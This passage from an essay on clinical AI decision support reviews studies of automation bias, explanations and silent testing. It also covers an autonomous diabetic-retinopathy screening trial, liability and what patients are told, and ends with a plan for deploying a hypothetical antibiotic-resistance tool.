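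This result is weak evidence about whether the doctors could catch errors. Nobody knew the right doses, so a doctor who moved towards the AI's dose may have been making a good or bad decision. An explanation that helped doctors accept good doses and reject bad ones could leave the average movement unchanged. The explanation was also a simple list of factors, and some doctors commented that these did not seem medically plausible. They had some reason to doubt the recommendation, but the list gave them no way to find a better dose.

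Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, measured weight on advice in a simulated triage task. Thirty-two physicians in Vienna read the records of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each one's chance of survival. They then saw an estimate they believed came from an AI system, sometimes with a chart of influential factors, and gave a second estimate. The median weight was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The physicians kept their first estimate in about 30 per cent of cases and otherwise typically moved halfway towards the advice.

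The researchers had generated the chart's values at random, so the physicians were right not to give more weight to advice that came with the chart. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show what a genuine explanation would have done. When later asked how much they had trusted each system, the physicians gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the one with the chart and 4 to the one without. A hospital that relied on trust ratings would have preferred the system with meaningless explanations.

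Explanations have also produced small gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9 per cent with AI predictions alone and 82.7 per cent with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. The explanations resembled dermatologists' own, so they may have been easier to compare with the image than an ordinary heat map. But the higher average doesn't show whether dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors, because it could come from accepting more right predictions, rejecting more wrong ones, or both.

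### Automation bias, time pressure and expertise

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who use decision support. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines two kinds of error that it can produce. A clinician makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an omission error by failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

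A doctor makes a commission error by prescribing the broad drug because version A wrongly displays "yes", even though a recent culture favours the narrow one. A nurse makes an omission error by failing to examine a deteriorating patient because the sepsis alarm did not sound. Most of the experiments above tested only commission errors. To test for omission errors, a hospital has to include cases where the software should have raised an alert but did not. Otherwise, a tool could pass even if it makes staff less watchful when there is no alert.

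The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows that the effect can be strong even when clinicians can see the evidence themselves. Twenty-seven radiologists saw a suggested standard category of suspicion for each mammogram before assigning one themselves.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
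| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers rather than real software, but the radiologists had the images in front of them. Being able to check an output therefore does not ensure that clinicians check it well. Only a test with users can show whether they check the output and reach the right conclusion.

The problem seems to get worse when outputs are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which users deferred more to an output as it became harder to verify, which supports the argument that opacity makes clinicians more likely to follow a tool. It also describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate at diagnosis when given wrong AI advice than when working without AI. Version A could therefore do harm even though a doctor is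 free to ignore it.

Time pressure makes checking even harder. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* (Ibrahim and Hudson, 2026) cites a pathology study in which highly trained experts with little time overturned their own correct assessments after wrong advice from AI. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, so a radiologist in their experiment could read nearly 200 words of reasoning and compare it with the scan. That may not be possible in a busy department, so their result for step-by-step reasoning may not hold there.

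Expertise usually helps. The very experienced mammogram readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be correct when the suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in October 2026, compared radiology residents at two levels of training. Those with more training showed much less automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), but the study had only 20 residents and used written descriptions instead of images. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear relationship between years of experience and following the AI's doses.

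A hospital should therefore test the people who will use the tool. If junior doctors prescribe most of the antibiotics at night, good results from infectious-disease consultants would be weak evidence of how many errors the night staff would catch. The consultants might also have recognised the wrong outputs without using version B's list. The hospital could compare them with consultants who used version A to see whether the list had helped.

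### From written cases to patients

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases, photographs or scans, which can bias the results in either direction. Participants could not examine a patient, repeat a blood pressure reading or call another hospital, so they had fewer ways to check an output than a doctor on a ward. But they also had no interruptions and knew researchers were watching their decisions, both of which probably made them more careful than usual.

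Most participants also used the tool for a single session and did not learn which outputs had been wrong. After several months, a doctor who sees culture results might discover that version A often fails for patients with catheters, or might stop looking for errors after a long run of correct outputs. Short experiments can't show which is more likely. Models newer than those in these trials make fewer mistakes, which benefits patients but gives clinicians less practice in noticing errors.

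Evidence from real consultations is scarce. *AI Consilium* reports that clinicians with language-model support do better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the effect varies and many studies are at risk of bias. In a 2026 trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying an AI system's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier was barely better than chance at distinguishing notes written with the system's help from notes written without it, which suggests that physicians were not copying wholesale. But the researchers had not planted errors, so the trial does not show whether physicians would have caught them.

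A hospital cannot ethically give doctors wrong advice about real patients to test whether they notice, but it can learn from the errors the tool makes anyway. If the tool predicts resistance, the hospital can do this on the day ward, where doctors enter their own choice before they see the output. It can compare that first choice, the output and the final prescription with the later culture result.

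In the earlier example, the day doctors overrode 145 of the 290 outputs they disagreed with, and in the favourable case 84 of those overrides corrected an error. That gives s = 84/120, or 70 per cent, and f = 61/170, or 36 per cent. The hospital could track both rates over time and compare them between versions A and B. The rates would leave out patients who never had a culture, and the emergency department could not produce them unless its doctors also recorded a choice before seeing the output.

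## What to do with a tool whose output cannot be checked

A test with known errors may show that doctors cannot tell version A's wrong outputs from its right ones. The hospital could then ask the developer to redesign the tool, treat its output like a laboratory result, let it act alone on a narrow task, keep it only for uses where mistakes do little harm, or not use it at all.

### Redesigning the tool

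Of these options, only a redesign would help doctors catch the errors themselves. Ibrahim and Hudson say that a clinician in high-stakes care needs the findings that drove the tool's output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the known error rates for patients with the same presentation. Version B provides the findings, if its ranking is faithful. Version C provides reasons, though not the model's. None of the three versions shows those error rates.

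The developer controls the software and would have to validate a new version, so the hospital may wait a long time. In the meantime, the hospital can change its own screens to show earlier cultures and the guideline beside version A's verdict, so that the doctor at least has something to compare the verdict with.

Some outputs, such as a patient's risk of dying within a year, cannot be checked however the tool is designed. Others can be checked, but not by every user. A family doctor may be unable to judge a photograph of the retina that an eye specialist could easily read, so a clinic could send the photograph to a specialist.

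### Using the output like a laboratory result

Doctors act on a potassium result without knowing how the analyser produced it, because the laboratory has tested the analyser, knows its error rate and keeps checking it. *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) objects to comparing decision support software with instruments of this kind. An X-ray or heart tracing records the patient's state and leaves the interpretation to the physician, while the software has already combined the patient's data with medical knowledge to produce a recommendation. To meet this objection, the developer would have to turn version A's "yes" into something more like a measurement, such as the chance that the bacterium resists the narrow drug.

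The hospital would also need separate error rates for "yes" and "no" answers. If 20 per cent of patients have a resistant bacterium, a "yes" from version A is right 59 per cent of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and a "no" is right 96 per cent of the time. A doctor who knows only that the tool is 85 per cent accurate overall will trust a "yes" too much and a "no" too little.

The best choice of drug after each answer depends on the harms of choosing wrongly. If failed treatment is c times as bad as needless use of the broad drug, the broad drug is the better choice when the chance of resistance is above 1/(1 + c). After a "no", the chance is about 4 per cent, so the narrow drug is better unless failure is more than about 23 times as bad as needless use. After a "yes", the broad drug is better unless needless use is at least 1.4 times as bad as failure. If the patient is stable and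 the doctor will see them again tomorrow, a "no" is nearly enough to decide on the narrow drug, while the choice after a "yes" needs more discussion. These figures apply to a patient of average risk, and the doctor should adjust them for any relevant information the model did not have.

Before relying on such figures, the hospital can run the software on its own patients without showing anyone the output. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (Hatherley, 2024) lists this "silent" testing as one way to reduce risk. During the test, no patient gets the wrong drug because of the tool, and doctors make their choices independently of it. In the earlier count of 1,000 patients, version A was right for about 50 more patients than the doctor was, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 17 to 83. After 300 patients, the interval would still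 include zero, so the hospital could not rule out that version A was no better than the doctor.

Testing has to continue once doctors can see the tool's output. Developers of safety-critical systems often write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a defined setting. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, argue that developers of clinical AI should keep updating the safety case after deployment with data from actual use, because patients, treatments and clinicians' habits change, partly in response to the software.

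Monitoring costs money, and hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that it should be the manufacturers' job, according to Healthcare Dive. A manufacturer could do the analysis, but the hospital would still have to supply the culture results from its records.

Monitoring does not flag individual errors, so this option suits decisions where an error soon becomes apparent and the doctor can still correct it.

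### Letting the tool act alone

IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore), the system mentioned earlier, screens for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the result. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. Staff in a primary care office take four photographs, and one algorithm reports within seconds whether their quality is good enough. Another has separate detectors for the typical signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages, and combines their results into a single answer. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy.

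*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 people at ten primary care sites. Existing staff ran it after four hours of training. Expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre graded them. The researchers could compare the two results for 819 people.

| System's answer | More than mild disease | No or mild disease |
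|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, the system detected 87.2 per cent of people with the disease, against a trial target of 85 per cent, and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it, against a target of 82.5 per cent. It detected all 16 people with the most advanced form. A nearly identical system had detected 97 per cent of cases in a laboratory dataset, so the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower in ordinary clinics.

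The trial has some weaknesses. The reading centre did not complete the grading for 40 people, and if the system had been wrong about all of them, it would have detected only 80.7 per cent of cases. The system gave no answer for another 33 because their photographs were too poor. Ten of those had the disease, so a clinic has to refer such patients instead of treating a missing answer as a negative result. The researchers recruited extra people at high risk, which makes a "detected" answer look more reliable than it would be in an average clinic. At least one author was affiliated with the system's maker. The trial also measured accuracy, not whether patients kept their sight.

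Still, the case for letting this system act alone is strong, mainly because screening without it often fails. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended. In earlier studies cited by Abràmoff and colleagues, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 per cent in a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues. Other makers have since developed similar systems, and *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of one in more than 1,200 patients.

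The design also limits the harm from false alarms. If the answer is "detected", an eye specialist examines the patient, so a false alarm leads to an extra visit but not to unnecessary treatment. But nobody examines the people whom the system clears. In the trial, 25 of those 581 people had the disease, and they might not find out until the next annual screening. The system also looks for only one disease. It did not flag six people with enlarged optic cups, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration.

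*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that taking the clinician out also removes a source of feedback. A clinic could restore some of that feedback by sending a random sample of cleared photographs to a specialist. If the error rate matched the trial's, a sample of 200 would contain about nine missed cases.

The maker accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the system, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. It makes sense here because nobody at the clinic judged the photographs, and the task is narrow enough for the maker to estimate how many errors to expect. The clinic presumably remains responsible for its own part, such as making the referral. For patients, the arrangement mostly determines whom they can claim against, and it gives the maker a financial reason to reduce errors.

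The American Medical Association opposes going further in this direction. Its delegates voted for AI to be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Applied as a general rule, this position would be hard to defend for a patient whose realistic alternative is no eye examination.

Version A is a weaker candidate for acting alone. Its errors would come to light sooner, because culture results arrive in a couple of days, but by then the patient would have been taking the wrong drug. There is also less to gain, because the patient is already in hospital with a doctor who can take a history. Removing the doctor from the decision would not give anyone access to care they now lack.

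### Low-stakes uses, or no tool at all

A tool's opacity matters little if its errors matter little. Ibrahim and Hudson give the example of software that predicts which patients will miss an appointment, where the worst result of an error is a gap in the schedule or an unnecessary text message. They judge how much explanation a tool needs partly by how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much freedom the clinician keeps, and how vulnerable the patients are.

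The stakes depend on how the tool is used, though, and that can change. If the clinic starts double-booking patients the software predicts will miss their appointments, those who do turn up will wait longer or get less of the doctor's time. A hospital that approves a tool as low-risk should therefore approve it only for a particular use, and reassess it when someone proposes another.

Version A could have a low-stakes use too. The hospital could hide its output from the prescriber and use it to pick out prescriptions for a pharmacist to check. On the earlier figures, the pharmacist would review prescriptions for 290 of every 1,000 patients, including 170 for whom only the tool was right, and could look for reasons in their records. The pharmacist would not review prescriptions for the 30 patients for whom both the doctor and the tool were wrong, and staff might assume that somebody had checked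 them.

A hospital should not use the tool if nobody has shown that it works there. Hatherley holds that hospitals should give systems with serious robustness problems a very narrow role, or not use them until researchers have established their reliability. But refusing a more accurate tool also has drawbacks, so the hospital should compare the tool with the care its patients get now, which may come from a careful doctor with time to read past culture results or from a tired doctor without that time.

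### Who answers for a decision the clinician could not assess

Suppose the hospital uses version A and a patient gets worse on the wrong drug. Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, says that in most US states the provider is liable whether or not AI was involved (quoted in Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). The doctor may be blamed for following a wrong output or for overriding a right one, even though they could not have known whether the output was right. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) calls this a "no-win" position.

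The argument that this is unfair goes back to Aristotle. Many philosophers hold that people are morally responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it well enough. Habli and colleagues apply both conditions to the AI Clinician, the sepsis model that recommends fluids and vasopressors. The clinician makes the final choice but doesn't control how the software interprets the data or know how it reached its recommendation. For example, patients lose fluid in ways that no device records, so the software might recommend more fluid for a patient who visibly has too much. The clinician can catch that mistake, but when a mistake is not visible, they must either work out the treatment independently, which makes the software nearly pointless, or accept the advice blindly.

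Working conditions can make physicians even less likely to question a tool's output. Giorgetti and colleagues imagine a clinic that buys a system which outperforms its physicians, asks the physicians only to review its outputs, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quick. The physicians soon approve everything and become the "liability sink" that Lawton and colleagues warn about, held liable for the system's errors.

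Clinicians choose which tools to rely on, and they can be responsible for that choice even when they cannot check the output. Ignorance is no excuse if it results from negligence, and neither is loss of control if it results from recklessness. A doctor who asks an untested chatbot for a dose and prescribes it has made a poor choice, even if nobody could have spotted the error in the answer.

The reply works much less well for the doctor in the emergency department at night, who chose neither version A nor the rules that make it hard to override. In Ibrahim and Hudson's invented case, the clinicians had even less choice. Triage software rates a woman with early sepsis as low risk. Senior doctors therefore see other patients first, though nobody decided to trust the software's rating of her, and she goes into septic shock.

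It seems fairest to divide responsibility by who made each choice. The developer would answer for the model and its advertised accuracy, the hospital for buying the tool and deciding how staff use it, and the doctor for facts only the doctor knew and for using the tool on patients it was not meant for.

Provider groups took a similar position in October 2026, when they called for developers to answer for generative AI devices, Vaidya reported. Their call mainly concerns future products, since no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way as of September, according to MedTech Dive, but the same reasoning applies to version A.

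A week later the American Medical Association published a framework that gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such clauses can make a customer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues, so a hospital that signs one may pay for errors in a model it could not inspect. According to Tanner, the association's principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable.

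That principle is sensible, but it does not always favour doctors and hospitals. For example, only the hospital can see that its night staff never override the tool. The American Hospital Association also told the FDA, in *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), that software recommendations are "only one of many inputs" to a clinician's decision. If so, clinicians should carry a fair share of the responsibility for the result. If they cannot weigh the recommendation, they have a stronger claim to relief from liability, but the association's description is wrong. Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026) reports that doctors now want such protection. A complete shield would go too far, because it would also protect the doctor who ignored a patient's warning about antibiotics taken abroad.

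Some developers have begun to accept part of the risk. Besides the maker of LumineticsCore, Tanner mentions Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah and has bought malpractice insurance. A hospital negotiating for version A could ask for similar terms. A refusal would not prove that the tool is bad, but the hospital should then ask what the developer knows about the tool's error rate.

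### What to tell patients

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, proposes that US informed consent law require clinicians to tell patients about AI when it is a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision, not just a background tool. Courts already treat a change of surgeon, a trainee's involvement or the use of an outside service to read a scan as relevant to consent, and Rodriguez argues that the same reasoning covers a judgement made by software. Clinicians would not have to give a technical explanation, and patients would have no right to veto the AI or demand a human alternative.

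Ibrahim and Hudson focus on what patients are told after something goes wrong. The UK's statutory duty of candour requires health care providers to tell patients about serious safety incidents, apologise and give an account of the known facts. In the sepsis case, the vendor refuses to reveal how its model works, so the clinicians cannot tell the woman why the model discounted her confusion. Ibrahim and Hudson distinguish this from ordinary medical uncertainty because somebody designed the system this way. They conclude that high-risk care should have a presumption against opaque tools, though strong benefits might sometimes outweigh it.

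The duty may require less than they suggest. A hospital that reports the known facts, including that it does not know why the software gave its answer, has been candid. Their case also shows how much investigators can learn without the vendor's help. The woman took beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and a fast heart rate was one of the main signs the model relied on. If the contract let the hospital rerun the model with a higher heart rate, it could test whether the beta-blockers explained the low score. A right to rerun past cases may therefore help patients more than a right to see the model's weights.

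Hatherley rejects a general duty to tell patients about the use of AI, and argues that such a duty could harm them. If a tool is too unreliable to use safely, telling the patient does not make it safer. It may instead let the hospital and developer say that the patient accepted the risk, and let the clinician feel that no further care is required. Disclosure also does not help a clinician explain an opaque output.

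Hatherley also denies that patients always need to know that AI was used. Clinicians' judgements draw on old lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients, and nobody expects them to list these. Hatherley does not think patients' wishes settle the question either, because in a homophobic society many might want to know whether their doctor is gay. By this reasoning, patients may not need to be told even if about 91 per cent of them want to know whether AI is used in their care, as a speaker told an FDA advisory committee, according to MedTech Dive.

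The two positions differ less than they seem to. Hatherley writes about decision support that plays "a merely assistive role", and treats giving an output an outsized role as a misuse of the tool. Rodriguez's rule applies once the AI becomes more than a background tool. They disagree most about tools like version A, where a clinician formally decides but may have little to add. For these tools, Hatherley would fix how the hospital uses them, and Rodriguez would tell the patient. A hospital can do both, as long as it does not ask the patient to sign away a claim.

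Disclosure is most useful when it changes what the patient does. Someone LumineticsCore has cleared should know that no person looked at the photographs and that the system did not check for glaucoma, because they might otherwise skip a full eye examination. With version A, a doctor who changed the prescription because of the output could tell the patient so, explain how often a "yes" is wrong, and ask about any antibiotics the record might not show, since the answer might reveal an error.

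### A choice for version A

Version A is best used like a laboratory test, and only on the day ward. The patients there are stable, the doctor has an hour, and the culture will show within a couple of days whether the output was right. The developer must first confirm that "need" means resistance to the narrow drug, and should ideally replace the "yes" with a calibrated probability. If the developer refuses to define "need", the hospital should not use the tool, because its staff could not say what would count as an error.

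The hospital would begin with a silent test on about 1,000 patients. If version A did better than the doctors, they would see its output after entering their own choice. The same screen would show its error rates for "yes" and "no", the old cultures and the guideline. The emergency department would not see the output, but a pharmacist could use it to select prescriptions for review in the morning.

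Several findings should change this choice.

| Finding | New choice |
|---|---|
| In the silent test, version A is no more accurate than the doctors | Do without it |
| Version A is much less accurate for patients with catheters | Hide its output for those patients |
| In a test with known errors, doctors choose the right drug more often with version B or C | Replace version A with the better version |
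| Doctors on the day ward stop looking for other evidence and follow nearly every output | Hide the output from prescribers and use it only to select cases for the pharmacist |
| In a randomised trial, patients do better when prescriptions follow the output automatically, and the developer accepts liability for its errors | Let it act alone for the kinds of patients in the trial |
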